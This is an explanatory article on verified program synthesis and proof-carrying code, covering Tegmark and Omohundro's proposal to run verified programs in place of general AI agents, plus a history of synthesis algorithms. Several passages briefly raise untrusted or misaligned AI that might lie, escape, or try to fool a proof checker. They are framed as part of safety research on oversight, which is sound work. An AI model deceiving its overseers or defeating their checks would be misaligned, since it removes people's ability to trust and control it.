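# Verified program synthesis as a route to useful AI without general agency: the claims and the obstacles

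## Programs, specifications and proofs

Verified program synthesis, which some researchers call vericoding, is the automatic production of a computer program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. It joins two older fields: program synthesis, which produces programs automatically from specifications, and formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Until recently, people wrote almost all large proofs about software by hand, and few programs justified the labour. Language models can now write both code and proofs. Some AI safety researchers want to use powerful AI to produce verified programs, and then run those programs instead of the AI.

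The specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the program must do, but not how. The program is the list of instructions the computer carries out. The proof is an argument, in a formal language, that the program meets the specification. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models write verified code, likens the specification to a contract and classes the proof as text that never runs. A user can delete the proof after checking it without changing the program.

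### The larger of two integers

Take a program f that receives two integers, x and y, and should return the larger. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, write the specification as a formula that must hold for all x and y:

> f(x, y) ≥ x, and f(x, y) ≥ y, and (f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y)

The formula defines which answers are right but not how to compute them. Requiring the result to be at least x and at least y rules out the smaller number. Requiring it to equal x or y rules out any number larger than both. Together, the two requirements allow exactly one result for each pair of inputs, but specifications of larger software are rarely this complete.

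One line of code is enough to meet them:

> if x > y then x else y

To prove it, let x and y be any integers and let r be the result. Either x is greater than y or it is not.

Suppose x > y. The program returns x, so r = x. Then r is at least x, at least y (because x > y), and equal to one of the inputs.

Suppose instead that x ≤ y. The program returns y, so r = y. Then r is at least x because x ≤ y, it is at least y because it equals y, and it is again one of the inputs.

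Every pair of integers falls under one of these two cases, including pairs of equal numbers, which fall under x ≤ y. So the program meets the specification for every input.

The same argument fails if a programmer types < in place of >. The program then returns x whenever x < y, but the proof would need x to be at least y in that case, which is a contradiction. A different program can also be correct. The formula (x + y + |x − y|) / 2 gives the larger number too and meets the same specification, by a different proof. Software that searches for programs can find the one-line version unaided, and *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15* (2016), a report on a contest between such systems, includes it as a simple example.

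### Proof and testing

Programmers usually gain confidence in code by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Each of these tests covers one input, while the proof above covers infinitely many because it does not rely on particular values of x or y.

A wrong program can pass many tests. Hu and colleagues consider the candidate x + 1 for the larger-of-two problem. It is correct whenever y is one more than x, as with the inputs 0 and 1, so testing only such pairs would never reveal the error. On 0 and 0 it returns 1, which equals neither input. An input like this, on which a candidate breaks its specification, is a counterexample.

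Real machines handle only finitely many numbers, but the possible inputs can still be too many to test. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

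The problem gets worse as programs grow. Dijkstra reasoned that if each component is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with probability of roughly p^N. If p is 99 percent, a program of a hundred components has about a 37 percent chance of being correct, and a program of a thousand has almost none. His remedy was to prove programs correct by reasoning about the instructions inside them, whereas a tester sees only inputs and outputs. The argument about x and y, for example, splits into cases exactly where the program does.

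Most programs also contain loops, and splitting into cases does not work for a loop that may run any number of times. Dijkstra handled loops by mathematical induction, proving that a statement is true before the loop begins and that each round keeps it true, so it is still true at the end. Such a statement is called a loop invariant. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a sorted list for the first entry at least as large as some target. The program keeps two markers, low and high, which start at the two ends of the list. The invariant is that every entry before low is smaller than the target, and every entry from high onwards is at least as large as the target.

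Before the loop starts, both stretches are empty, so the invariant holds. Each round compares the entry at low with the target. If the entry is smaller, low moves one place past it. Otherwise, everything from that entry onwards is large enough, because the list is sorted, and high moves down to low. Both moves preserve the invariant and shrink the gap between the markers, so the loop must end. When the markers meet, the invariant amounts to the specification that everything before the meeting point is too small and everything after it is large enough. The computer can run the search without the invariant, but somebody has to supply it for the proof.

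Verification is also stricter than testing because it can reject a correct program that lacks a proof. Zhao and colleagues, for example, count a submission as a failure if its code is correct but an invariant is missing.

### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

Almost nobody checks proofs about real software by eye. Two kinds of tool do the work.

An automatic verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, takes code that the programmer has annotated with conditions that must hold at various points. It turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values can make a set of formulas true. *Z3*, the paper on the solver that Dafny relies on, lists arithmetic, arrays and fixed-length bit strings among the subjects of such formulas. For the larger-of-two program, the verifier in effect has the solver look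 for integers x and y for which the result breaks the specification. If no such integers exist, the program is correct. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample. For the candidate x + 1, it could return x = 0 and y = 0.

An example in Dafny's introductory guide shows what a "permitted input" is. A piece of code takes x and y and returns x + y, called "more", and x − y, called "less". Its author promises that less < x < more. Dafny rightly rejects the code, because y could be zero or negative. The author then adds a precondition, a requirement on the inputs, that y be greater than zero, and the code passes. Any other code that uses this piece must now come with a proof that the y it supplies is positive, and it can then rely on the promise about the results.

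Solvers do not always reach an answer. Zhao and colleagues note that some formulas fall outside what any procedure can decide, and the solver then runs forever or returns "unknown". A rejection from an automatic verifier can therefore mean either that the code is wrong or that the solver needs more help, and the Dafny guide says the two can be difficult to tell apart.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes a proof as a series of commands, each of which changes what remains to be proved, until nothing remains. A small program at the core of the system, called the proof checker, then tests whether every step follows the rules of logic. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces this design to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built in 1967. Using a proof assistant takes more work than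 using an automatic verifier, because the user has to find the steps, but it can handle statements that no solver settles unaided.

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a program and its proof can sit in one file. In February 2026, according to Lean's chief architect Leonardo de Moura, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved it correct (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). The central theorem, given in a presentation from the project (Lean (2026)), is that compressing any sequence of bytes at any compression setting and then decompressing the result gives back the original, provided that the original fits within a stated size limit. Like the specification of the larger of two integers, this is a condition that holds for all inputs, though the program is far longer.

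### Programs, models, tools and agents

All the examples so far are programs in the traditional sense. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes these from modern AI by how they are made. A standard program is a list of instructions for a task, whereas an AI system learns the task from data or experience. Training adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, in a neural network until the network scores well, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. In this section, a "learned model" is the product of such training.

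What a system can do in the world depends on how broad its tasks are, who chooses its goal, and whether it acts on its own, so knowing how it was made is not enough to determine what it can do.

| | Width of tasks | Who picks the goal | Acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | What its authors wrote it to do | Its authors | Only in the ways its instructions lay down |
| Learned model | From one task, such as recognising images, to very many | Its trainers, through the training score; often its user too, through a request | Not by itself: it turns inputs into outputs |
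| Tool AI | A bounded task | Its user | No: people decide what to do with the answer |
| General agent | Many kinds of task | A person may set the broad aim; the system chooses the steps, and may form goals of its own | Yes: it plans and carries out actions |

The rows overlap. "Program" and "model" describe what a system consists of, while "tool" and "agent" describe what it does and under whose direction, so the same model can be a tool or an agent. A language model that describes investment strategies is a tool, but it becomes an agent if it is given access to a brokerage account and allowed to place the trades. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which uses a similar example, attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure the system, not to which tools it can use. Systems without AI can also act unsupervised. A thermostat switches on the heating by itself, but it does nothing else,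 and a person sets its goal by choosing the temperature.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score features of this sort from 0 to 5. They give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, or breadth of tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets a 3 and a 1. These systems are now old, but their scores show that a more autonomous system can be less general. The car acts in traffic with little help but can only drive, while the chatbot could discuss almost anything but only responded to what users typed.

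Aguirre sees the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. He recommends tool AI instead, though he uses the term more loosely than the table does and includes some narrow agents that people can reliably control. He prefers tool AI partly because its behavior is easier to predict. No human could foresee the moves of a top chess program, but it will generally do nothing except play chess. It is hard to predict even what kinds of things a general-purpose model will do.

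### Trusting the program without trusting its author

The result of checking a proof does not depend on who wrote it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses this fact to let a computer safely run code from an untrusted supplier. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which specifies what foreign code may do. The supplier does the hard work of finding a proof that the code obeys the policy, and sends the proof with the code. A simple program on the owner's computer checks the proof quickly, after which the code can run any number of times without further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail. In the rare case where it succeeds, the code is still safe to run, because the proof is valid for it.

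Mathematicians have begun to benefit in the same way. No mathematician can personally verify every result they build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean lets them collaborate with people they have never met, because it checks each contribution.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend the reasoning to AI. They argue that checking a proof takes little computation and is equally reliable whether or not the system that produced the proof shares human aims. People could then rely on a program with a proof even if they had no reason to trust the AI that wrote it.

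## The proposal to deploy verified programs instead of general-purpose AI

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) only as programs that come with proofs. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people.

The proposal starts from doubts about current safety methods. AI companies mostly train their models on human judgements of the models' answers, which makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this inadequate against an adversary who searches for the remaining cases. They also doubt that careful release would solve the problem. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, someone leaked its weights within a week.

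Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful malicious AI may find out how. But the theorem shows only that a proof exists. The proof could be as long as a list of all the machine's states, so a system could be safe without anyone ever being able to prove it.

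### The three-step plan

The 2023 plan has three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn them into proof-carrying code, meaning programs with their proofs attached.
3. Build hardware and operating systems that run only code with a valid proof, under a worldwide standard that sets stricter specifications for riskier uses.

People keep control of the specifications, though AI helps to write them. AI writes the code and the proofs, but it is not allowed to write the proof checker.

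To explain the third step, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the plan, neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety, and the chips in data centres would not run the design software unless it had a safety certificate. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get this protection first, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. The plan assumes that somebody can make the hardware compulsory.

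### Proof-carrying code

The second step takes its name and method from *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), which addresses a problem with operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can reach all of a computer's memory. Some applications would run faster if they could install their own code in the kernel, but faulty or malicious code could corrupt everything else. The kernel could check every memory access while the code runs, but this slows the code down. It could also accept code only from trusted people, but they make mistakes too.

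One of their examples shows how a proof can replace both. A kernel keeps a table with one entry for each running application, made up of a tag and a piece of data. Each application may install code that works on its own entry. The code may read the tag and the data, but it may never change the tag, and it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. It may not touch other entries.

Suppose an application supplies code that changes the data. A program called a verification-condition generator works through the code from the last instruction to the first and collects everything that must be true for each instruction to be allowed. If the code tests the tag first, and skips the change when the tag is zero, the main condition is:

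> if the tag is not zero, the code may change the data

This is one of the kernel's rules, so the proof is easy. If the code changes the data without testing the tag, the condition is instead:

> the code may change the data

This has no proof, because the rules forbid the change when the tag is zero.

The supplier computes the condition in order to prove it. As Necula explains, the receiving computer then recomputes the condition from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it. The computer therefore rejects a harmful program even if the supplier attaches a valid proof about harmless code.

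Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, short programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than filters made safe by the other methods compared, because they needed no extra checks while running. Software found all the proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops. The rules covered only access to memory, so a filter could pick out the wrong messages and still pass. Necula and Lee named generating proofs as the main practical difficulty.

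Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning can overcome this difficulty by finding proofs too complex for people to create. They would then use much more ambitious specifications. An organisation could require that its AGI never lie, escape or invent biological weapons, and run only versions that provably meet those requirements. The packet filters are weak evidence that this would work, since their rules covered only which parts of memory a short program could access.

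### Neural networks for learning, ordinary code for running

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. Networks would still discover knowledge, write programs and find proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that deploying verified programs need not give up what makes modern AI powerful, because the advantage of neural networks lies in learning. A small change to a network's weight usually changes its score slightly, so the training software can calculate which changes will improve it. Python programs can't be improved this way, so a search has to try them as separate candidates. But once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can carry it out on similar chips, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance.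 The argument assumes that a trained network contains an algorithm that someone could write down separately.

The proposal includes two ways to extract what an AI has learned. A language model could write the code directly, much as scientists have expressed their knowledge of falling objects in equations. Or a second AI could study the weights of the first and reconstruct what it learned. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, describes a talk in which Tegmark called this second system an "AI neuroscientist" and gave the example of turning a neural network into a Python program.

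Tegmark and Omohundro worried that the direct method might start working only after somebody had built AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. Humans are the only species that can put their knowledge into explicit form fairly well, so an AI might need human-level general intelligence to do the same.

### Tegmark's 2025 talk and the conjecture

In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) presented a version of the proposal with a more modest end product. He urged people to use their most powerful future neural networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, and then export the results into verified software instead of deploying the networks themselves. The 2023 plan led to AGI made of verified programs, whereas the talk recommended "controllable tool AI", in which no single program would have to be generally intelligent. Tegmark thinks such tools could do much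 of what people want from AI, such as curing cancer and travelling to the stars.

Tegmark compared the network to a human expert. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for the code, verify it, and use it to fly the rocket, rather than put Bengio on board to steer.

Somebody would still have to build and run the powerful networks, at least inside a laboratory, to make the discoveries and write the programs. The proposal limits where such networks operate, so the laboratory would need other protection against a dangerous one.

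In the talk, Tegmark also conjectured that the fraction of a network's knowledge that it can export as code grows with its intelligence. Cats cannot code, while people can write a modest fraction of what they know as code. Tegmark therefore expects an AI close to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans, to be very good at analysing what it knows and exporting it as provably safe code.

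The comparison with animals had been a reason for concern in 2023, and here it became a reason for optimism. It can be both, because if the conjecture is true, export works best with the most intelligent networks, which are also likely to be the most dangerous to run. The fraction of abilities that can be exported could also stop growing at, say, a third, and the rest could include the most useful ones. People can write down how to calculate a rocket's course, for example, but most cannot do the same for recognising a friend's face.

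### Secure program synthesis

In 2026 a group of researchers took up work on verified programs under the name "secure program synthesis", which means producing a program, its specification and its proof together. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) uses "vericoding" for a narrower task, in which the AI starts from a finished formal specification. Secure program synthesis includes drafting the specification because "secure" has no fixed mathematical meaning. For example, a payment system needs a rule against spending the same coin twice, which would be meaningless for a text editor.

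Much of the agenda concerns specifications. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, an announcement for a 2026 programme run by the research organisations Apart Research and Atlas Computing, gives as the reason that the bottleneck moves to specifying and validating code as code becomes easier to generate. Apart Research's *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* (2026) had four tracks. Participants could extract specifications from documents and old code, test whether a specification captures what people intended, generate and rank programs from specifications, or look for ways to break proof tools.

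The immediate aim is better software. The essay series *Secure Program Synthesis* opens by remarking that, as the world produces more code, "it'd be great for any of that code to be any good". Quinn Dougherty, a contributor, thinks software urgently needs hardening because AI has become so good at finding security holes that attackers seem to have the advantage. In the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026), Dougherty also asks whether progress in the field will help secure AI itself, and suggests assuming by default that it will not.

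Von Hippel (2026) writes in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* that aligning AI with human aims may be impossible, so people will need ways to audit the work of useful models they cannot trust. Formal proofs make this possible for code, whichever model wrote it. But von Hippel expects most useful AI to consist of agents, and wants to build secure enclosures for them to operate in. Tegmark would rather export the networks' learned knowledge without deploying the networks themselves.

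The two aims can also conflict. A reader asked von Hippel whether this research might make misaligned agents better at coding, and so more capable in general. Von Hippel shared the concern but expected AI to become superhuman at software engineering soon regardless, perhaps before it was any good at formal methods. Von Hippel therefore preferred to advance formal methods, to keep some possibility of control.

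Many other supporters of verification also want better software without proposing to replace general AI. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) want the United States to make mathematical verification a national mission, as they argue in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) and de Moura discuss the vision of a verified software stack, in which each layer has proofs. The related Guaranteed Safe AI framework adds a model of the world so that proofs can cover the effects of an AI's outputs. The British research agency ARIA funds work to extend verification beyond software.

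### Five claims

The case for replacing general-purpose AI with verified programs depends on five claims.

1. People can state precisely what they want. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and suggest starting with easier ones. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A computer that lets nobody in would satisfy this, however, so people who want a useful program must also specify what it should accomplish. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, counts working out such requirements among the toughest disciplines in the field.

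2. AI can find the program and the proof. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that AI already copes with enormous searches in chess and Go, and that dividing a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If each symbol can take two values, there are 2^40 possible proofs of 40 symbols, about 1.1 trillion. Two separate proofs of 20 symbols require a search through only 2^20 + 2^20 candidates, about 2.1 million. They expect such divisions to work often, because good programmers already build large programs from small parts and have an informal argument for why each part is correct. By 2025 Tegmark could also point to rapid progress: success at proving existing code correct had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

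3. Checking is cheap and does not depend on trusting the author. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the program or the proof, either of which may be too long to read. Von Hippel adds a demanding condition, which is that the checker must withstand an AI that deliberately tries to fool it.

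4. Enough useful ability can be put into such programs. The reasoning combines Tegmark's conjecture with the argument that networks are better than code at learning but not at running what they have learned. How much is enough depends on the goal. The 2023 plan needs verified code that amounts to AGI, while the 2025 version needs only tools good enough for people to do without the networks.

5. The programs would displace general agents. Tegmark's 2025 argument is that people can get much of what they want from tools if they take the time to develop them, and so have less reason to release something they cannot control. The 2023 plan relies on compulsion, through chips that run only compliant code. This claim does not follow from the others. A company could use excellent verified programs and general agents side by side, and might use the agents to write the programs.

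Only those who want to replace general AI need the last two claims:

| | People can state what they want | AI can find program and proof | Checking is cheap and needs no trust in the author | Enough ability fits into programs | Programs displace general agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Needed, including safety rules for AGI | Needed | Needed | Needed, up to AGI | Needed, through hardware |
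| Tegmark, 2025 | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, for tools | Needed, through people's choices |
| Von Hippel | Needed, for code | Needed | Needed, even against a hostile AI | Not needed | Not needed |
| Kleppmann | Needed, for the software in question | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Even Tegmark's practical work mostly bears on the first three. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean challenged programmers to verify the messaging app Signal. Success would be strong evidence that people and AI can specify and verify widely used software. But programmers already knew how to write Signal, so verifying it would not require anyone to extract an ability from a neural network, and the verified program would not replace a general agent.

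## Searching for a program that meets a specification

Computer scientists were trying to derive programs from specifications decades before language models existed. They found methods that work well on small problems and proved that no algorithm can solve some larger ones efficiently.

### Church's problem

In 1957 the American logician Alonzo Church asked how to derive a circuit from a logical requirement on its behaviour. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication line between two clients. Each client sends a request signal and waits for a grant. The specification has three parts:

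> The arbiter never gives grants to both clients at once.
> Whenever client 1 makes a request, client 1 gets a grant then or later.
> Whenever client 2 makes a request, client 2 gets a grant then or later.

A circuit like this runs forever, and at every clock tick it must produce its outputs using only the inputs received so far. Suppose a specification required each output to equal the next input. Every sequence of inputs has a correct sequence of outputs, but no circuit can meet the specification, because each output would depend on an input that has not yet arrived.

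Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. At each tick the environment chooses the inputs and the circuit chooses the outputs, and the circuit wins if the whole infinite sequence meets the specification. A correct circuit is therefore a winning strategy. Their algorithm determines whether the circuit has such a strategy and, if so, constructs one that needs only finite memory.

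Their solution was far too slow to use. It first translates the specification into an automaton, a table of states and the moves between them. The table's size can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials. Larry Stockmeyer, who studied the translation in a 1974 thesis, predicted that any attempt to find an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

The resulting program may also surprise whoever wrote the specification. Finkbeiner points out that an arbiter can meet all three requirements by ignoring all requests and alternating between the two clients.

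### Guessing and checking

Many programs just take an input, return an output and stop. Polgreen, in *Program Synthesis*, writes the task of finding one as a logical formula:

> ∃P ∀x. σ(P, x)

In words, there is a program P such that, for every input x, the specification σ holds. Combining "there is" with "for every" makes the problem difficult, because a synthesizer has to search infinitely many programs for one that is correct on infinitely many inputs.

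The most popular method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, splits the formula in two. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues described it in 2006, and it got its name in 2008 (Solar-Lezama 2018, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*). A guesser finds a program that works on a short list of inputs. A checker, usually an SMT solver, then searches for an input on which that program fails. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the guesser tries again.

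Polgreen's slides follow the method through the specification for the larger of two integers:

1. The list is empty, so any program will do, and the guesser proposes x. The checker finds that this fails when x = 1 and y = 2, because the program returns 1.
2. The next candidate must return 2 on that input. The guesser proposes y, which does. The checker finds that y fails when x = 2 and y = 1.
3. The next candidate must return 2 on both inputs. The guesser proposes "if x ≥ y then x else y". The checker establishes that no counterexample exists, so the program is correct for all integers.

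The last check doubles as the proof, so nobody has to write one separately.

The guesser's choice in the third round was lucky, because the program 1 + 1 also returns 2 on both inputs. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, reports a run in which the first two counterexamples were (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the guesser next proposed the constant 1. That failed on (0, 0). It then proposed x + y, which is right on all three inputs but fails on (1, 1). It reached the conditional program only after that.

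Counterexamples save work because each one eliminates every program that fails on the same input. The pair (1, 2), for instance, rules out x + y and the constant 0 as well as x. In the run that Alur and colleagues describe, the guesser went through about 200 expressions, but only five needed the solver's slower check.

The method can also fail badly. Solar-Lezama gives the example of choosing a constant c so that x never equals y + c, whatever x and y are. No such constant exists, but each counterexample rules out only one value of c, x − y. With 32-bit numbers, the synthesizer could try about 4.3 billion constants before establishing that none works. With unlimited integers, it would never stop. Guessing and checking works best when wrong programs fail on many inputs.

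### The number of possible programs

Alur and colleagues tested three early synthesizers and found that in every case the difficulty was the number of possible programs, not checking each candidate. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, as it does for proofs, because each extra symbol multiplies the possibilities.

Syntax-guided synthesis addresses this by having the user supply, along with the specification, a grammar that defines which expressions the synthesizer may consider. The grammar that Alur and colleagues used for the larger-of-two problem allows 768 integer expressions of size six, the size of the correct answer. A grammar that is too small may not contain an answer. For example, if it allows only sums of x, y and constants, no expression gives the larger number for every input.

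Synthesizers also keep only one of any group of expressions that give the same outputs on the inputs collected so far. When the only input on the list is x = 0 and y = 1, the expressions x and 0 both give 0, so the guesser keeps one and discards the other. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) says that this saves a great deal of work but leaves the growth exponential.

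Better algorithms raised the limit considerably. At the first annual contest between syntax-guided synthesizers, in 2014, every entrant could find a program that returns the larger of two numbers. Only one could find a program for the largest of three, and none could for the largest of four. By 2017 the best synthesizer could handle 21 numbers. The program for 21 had a size of 1,621 and took 35 minutes to find, while problems with up to ten numbers took less than five seconds.

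EUSolver, which won the contest's general category in 2017, divided problems into parts. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, x and y, the expression x is correct on some inputs and y is correct on the rest. EUSolver found these two short expressions and a test, x ≤ y, that separates the two groups of inputs, then combined them into a conditional. It did not have to search through all expressions as long as the final one. This gives some support to Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that dividing a problem makes an enormous search manageable. But finding the largest number is unusually easy to divide, because each number is itself the right answer on some inputs.

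Even the program for 21 numbers is modest by a programmer's standards, since a person would write a short loop that works for any quantity of numbers. The contest's format did not allow solutions that called themselves, and the early test problems asked only for code without loops.

However, the same kind of search can supply a missing part of a proof. For example, a loop can add m to n by counting i down from m to zero while counting j up from n. The loop invariant, that i + j = m + n and i is never negative, proves that j ends up equal to m + n. *Search-based Program Synthesis* treats the invariant as an unknown formula and the conditions it must meet as the specification, so a synthesizer can search for it as it would for a program.

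### Programs that run for ever

Church's arbiter belongs to a class that computer scientists call reactive systems, which keep responding to their surroundings without end. Communication protocols and the controllers inside machines are other examples. Their specifications need to mention time, and since the 1980s researchers have mostly written them in linear temporal logic (LTL). It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The second requirement on the arbiter becomes:

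> always (request 1 → eventually grant 1)

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published a method that synthesizes a system from any LTL specification that some system can meet. Its running time is doubly exponential in the length n of the specification. It grows roughly like 2^(2^n), which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6.

The first exponential comes from building an automaton whose states record which parts of the specification the system still has to satisfy, since a specification with n parts has up to 2^n combinations of them. This automaton may have several possible next states after the same inputs and outputs, but the game between circuit and environment must have exactly one position after each move. The second exponential comes from building another automaton that tracks many possible states of the first at once.

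Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, report that this cost discouraged many practitioners from ever trying synthesis on sizeable systems. They avoid it by restricting the specifications. Their fragment of LTL, called GR(1), consists of statements of this form:

> if p₁, …, pₘ each happen infinitely often, then q₁, …, qₙ each happen infinitely often

The p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees about the system. The user can add rules about what may happen from one tick to the next. Because the user supplies the requirements in a form that already has one next state for each move, the synthesizer skips both of the slow translations. The work is then proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states in the design. This is less work, but the problem is still hard because N can be exponential in the number of components.

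Bloem and colleagues tried the method on a real industrial standard, a bus designed by the chip company Arm. A bus is a set of wires that carries data between parts of a chip. Up to 16 components, called masters, can request this bus, and an arbiter decides which one gets it. One of the guarantees is fairness, which means that a master that keeps requesting the bus eventually gets it. Arm's standard does not require fairness, but without it the arbiter would not have to serve any master.

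The synthesizer took a few seconds to produce an arbiter for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size hardly depended on the number of masters. The synthesized arbiter worked with manually written components, but it could do anything once the environment broke one of the assumptions.

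The specification was more useful than the circuit in some ways. Bloem and colleagues found it shorter and easier to modify than handwritten code, and staff at Arm's help desk quickly spotted errors in an early version of the specification. The synthesizer also exposed requirements that no circuit could meet at the same time.

Later methods try to reduce the size of the result directly. The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* describe bounded synthesis, which looks for the smallest implementation instead of extracting whatever strategy the game yields.

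### Limits that hold for any synthesizer

Many estimates of the difficulty of computational problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms found by AI, including the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has lost its premise.

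The main limits on reactive synthesis do not depend on any unproven assumption. Finkbeiner reports that synthesis from LTL is complete for doubly exponential time, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve in that time. Mathematicians have proved that some of those problems cannot be solved in singly exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case of LTL synthesis in singly exponential time either.

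An even stronger limit applies to systems made of several parts. Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis is undecidable when two processes each receive information from the environment that the other does not. This means no algorithm can correctly determine for every such specification whether a solution exists. If the processes form a pipeline, in which each passes information to the next, the problem is decidable but requires an extremely large amount of computation.

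These results apply to language models as much as to older synthesizers, but they concern methods that must handle every specification. They don't prevent a person or an AI from finding a program for a particular specification. Engineers build distributed systems all the time, although no algorithm could design all of them on demand.

If the program must be short and have no loops, a computer can quickly test any candidate on a fixed list of inputs. Whether finding a program that passes must be slow in general depends on whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, but a clever algorithm might not need to examine them all.

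The refutation has not made existing synthesizers faster. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What reached users

Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2015) describe Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel 2013, as a first mass-market product of this kind of research. A user types a few examples of what a column should contain, and Excel finds a program that fits them and fills in the rest. *Search-based Program Synthesis* gives the example of a list of names in which "Nancy FreeHafer" should become "FreeHafer, N." and "Jan Kotas" should become "Kotas, J.". The program takes everything after the first space, then adds a comma, the first letter of the original name and a full stop.

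The language for these programs is tiny. *Search-based Program Synthesis* presents a simplified version in which a program can join pieces of text, cut a piece out of a text, measure a text's length and find where one text occurs in another. The small language keeps the search small enough to run in a spreadsheet. But the specification consists only of the examples, so nothing guarantees that the program will be correct on the other rows. From "Mary Ann Smith", the program above would produce "Ann Smith, M.", and the user would have to notice the error.

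Superoptimizers use a much stronger specification. They search for a faster program that gives the same result as an existing one on every input. Suppose a program needs the average of two 32-bit numbers, rounded down. Computing (x + y) / 2 can go wrong, because the sum may not fit into 32 bits. The safe approach is to convert both numbers to 64 bits first. A superoptimizer can look for an equivalent program that never leaves 32 bits, and one answer is:

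> (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) shifted right by one place)

The first part keeps the binary digits that the two numbers share, and the second adds half the value of the digits that differ. For 6 and 3, which are 110 and 011 in binary, the parts are 2 and 2, and their sum is 4, the average of 4.5 rounded down. Most programmers would not think of this, but the original program defines exactly what the new one must compute, and a solver can check that the two always agree. Superoptimizers have mainly reached users through compilers, the software that translates source code into machine instructions. In the early 1990s, developers of the GNU C compiler used one to find short instruction sequences and built them into the compiler.

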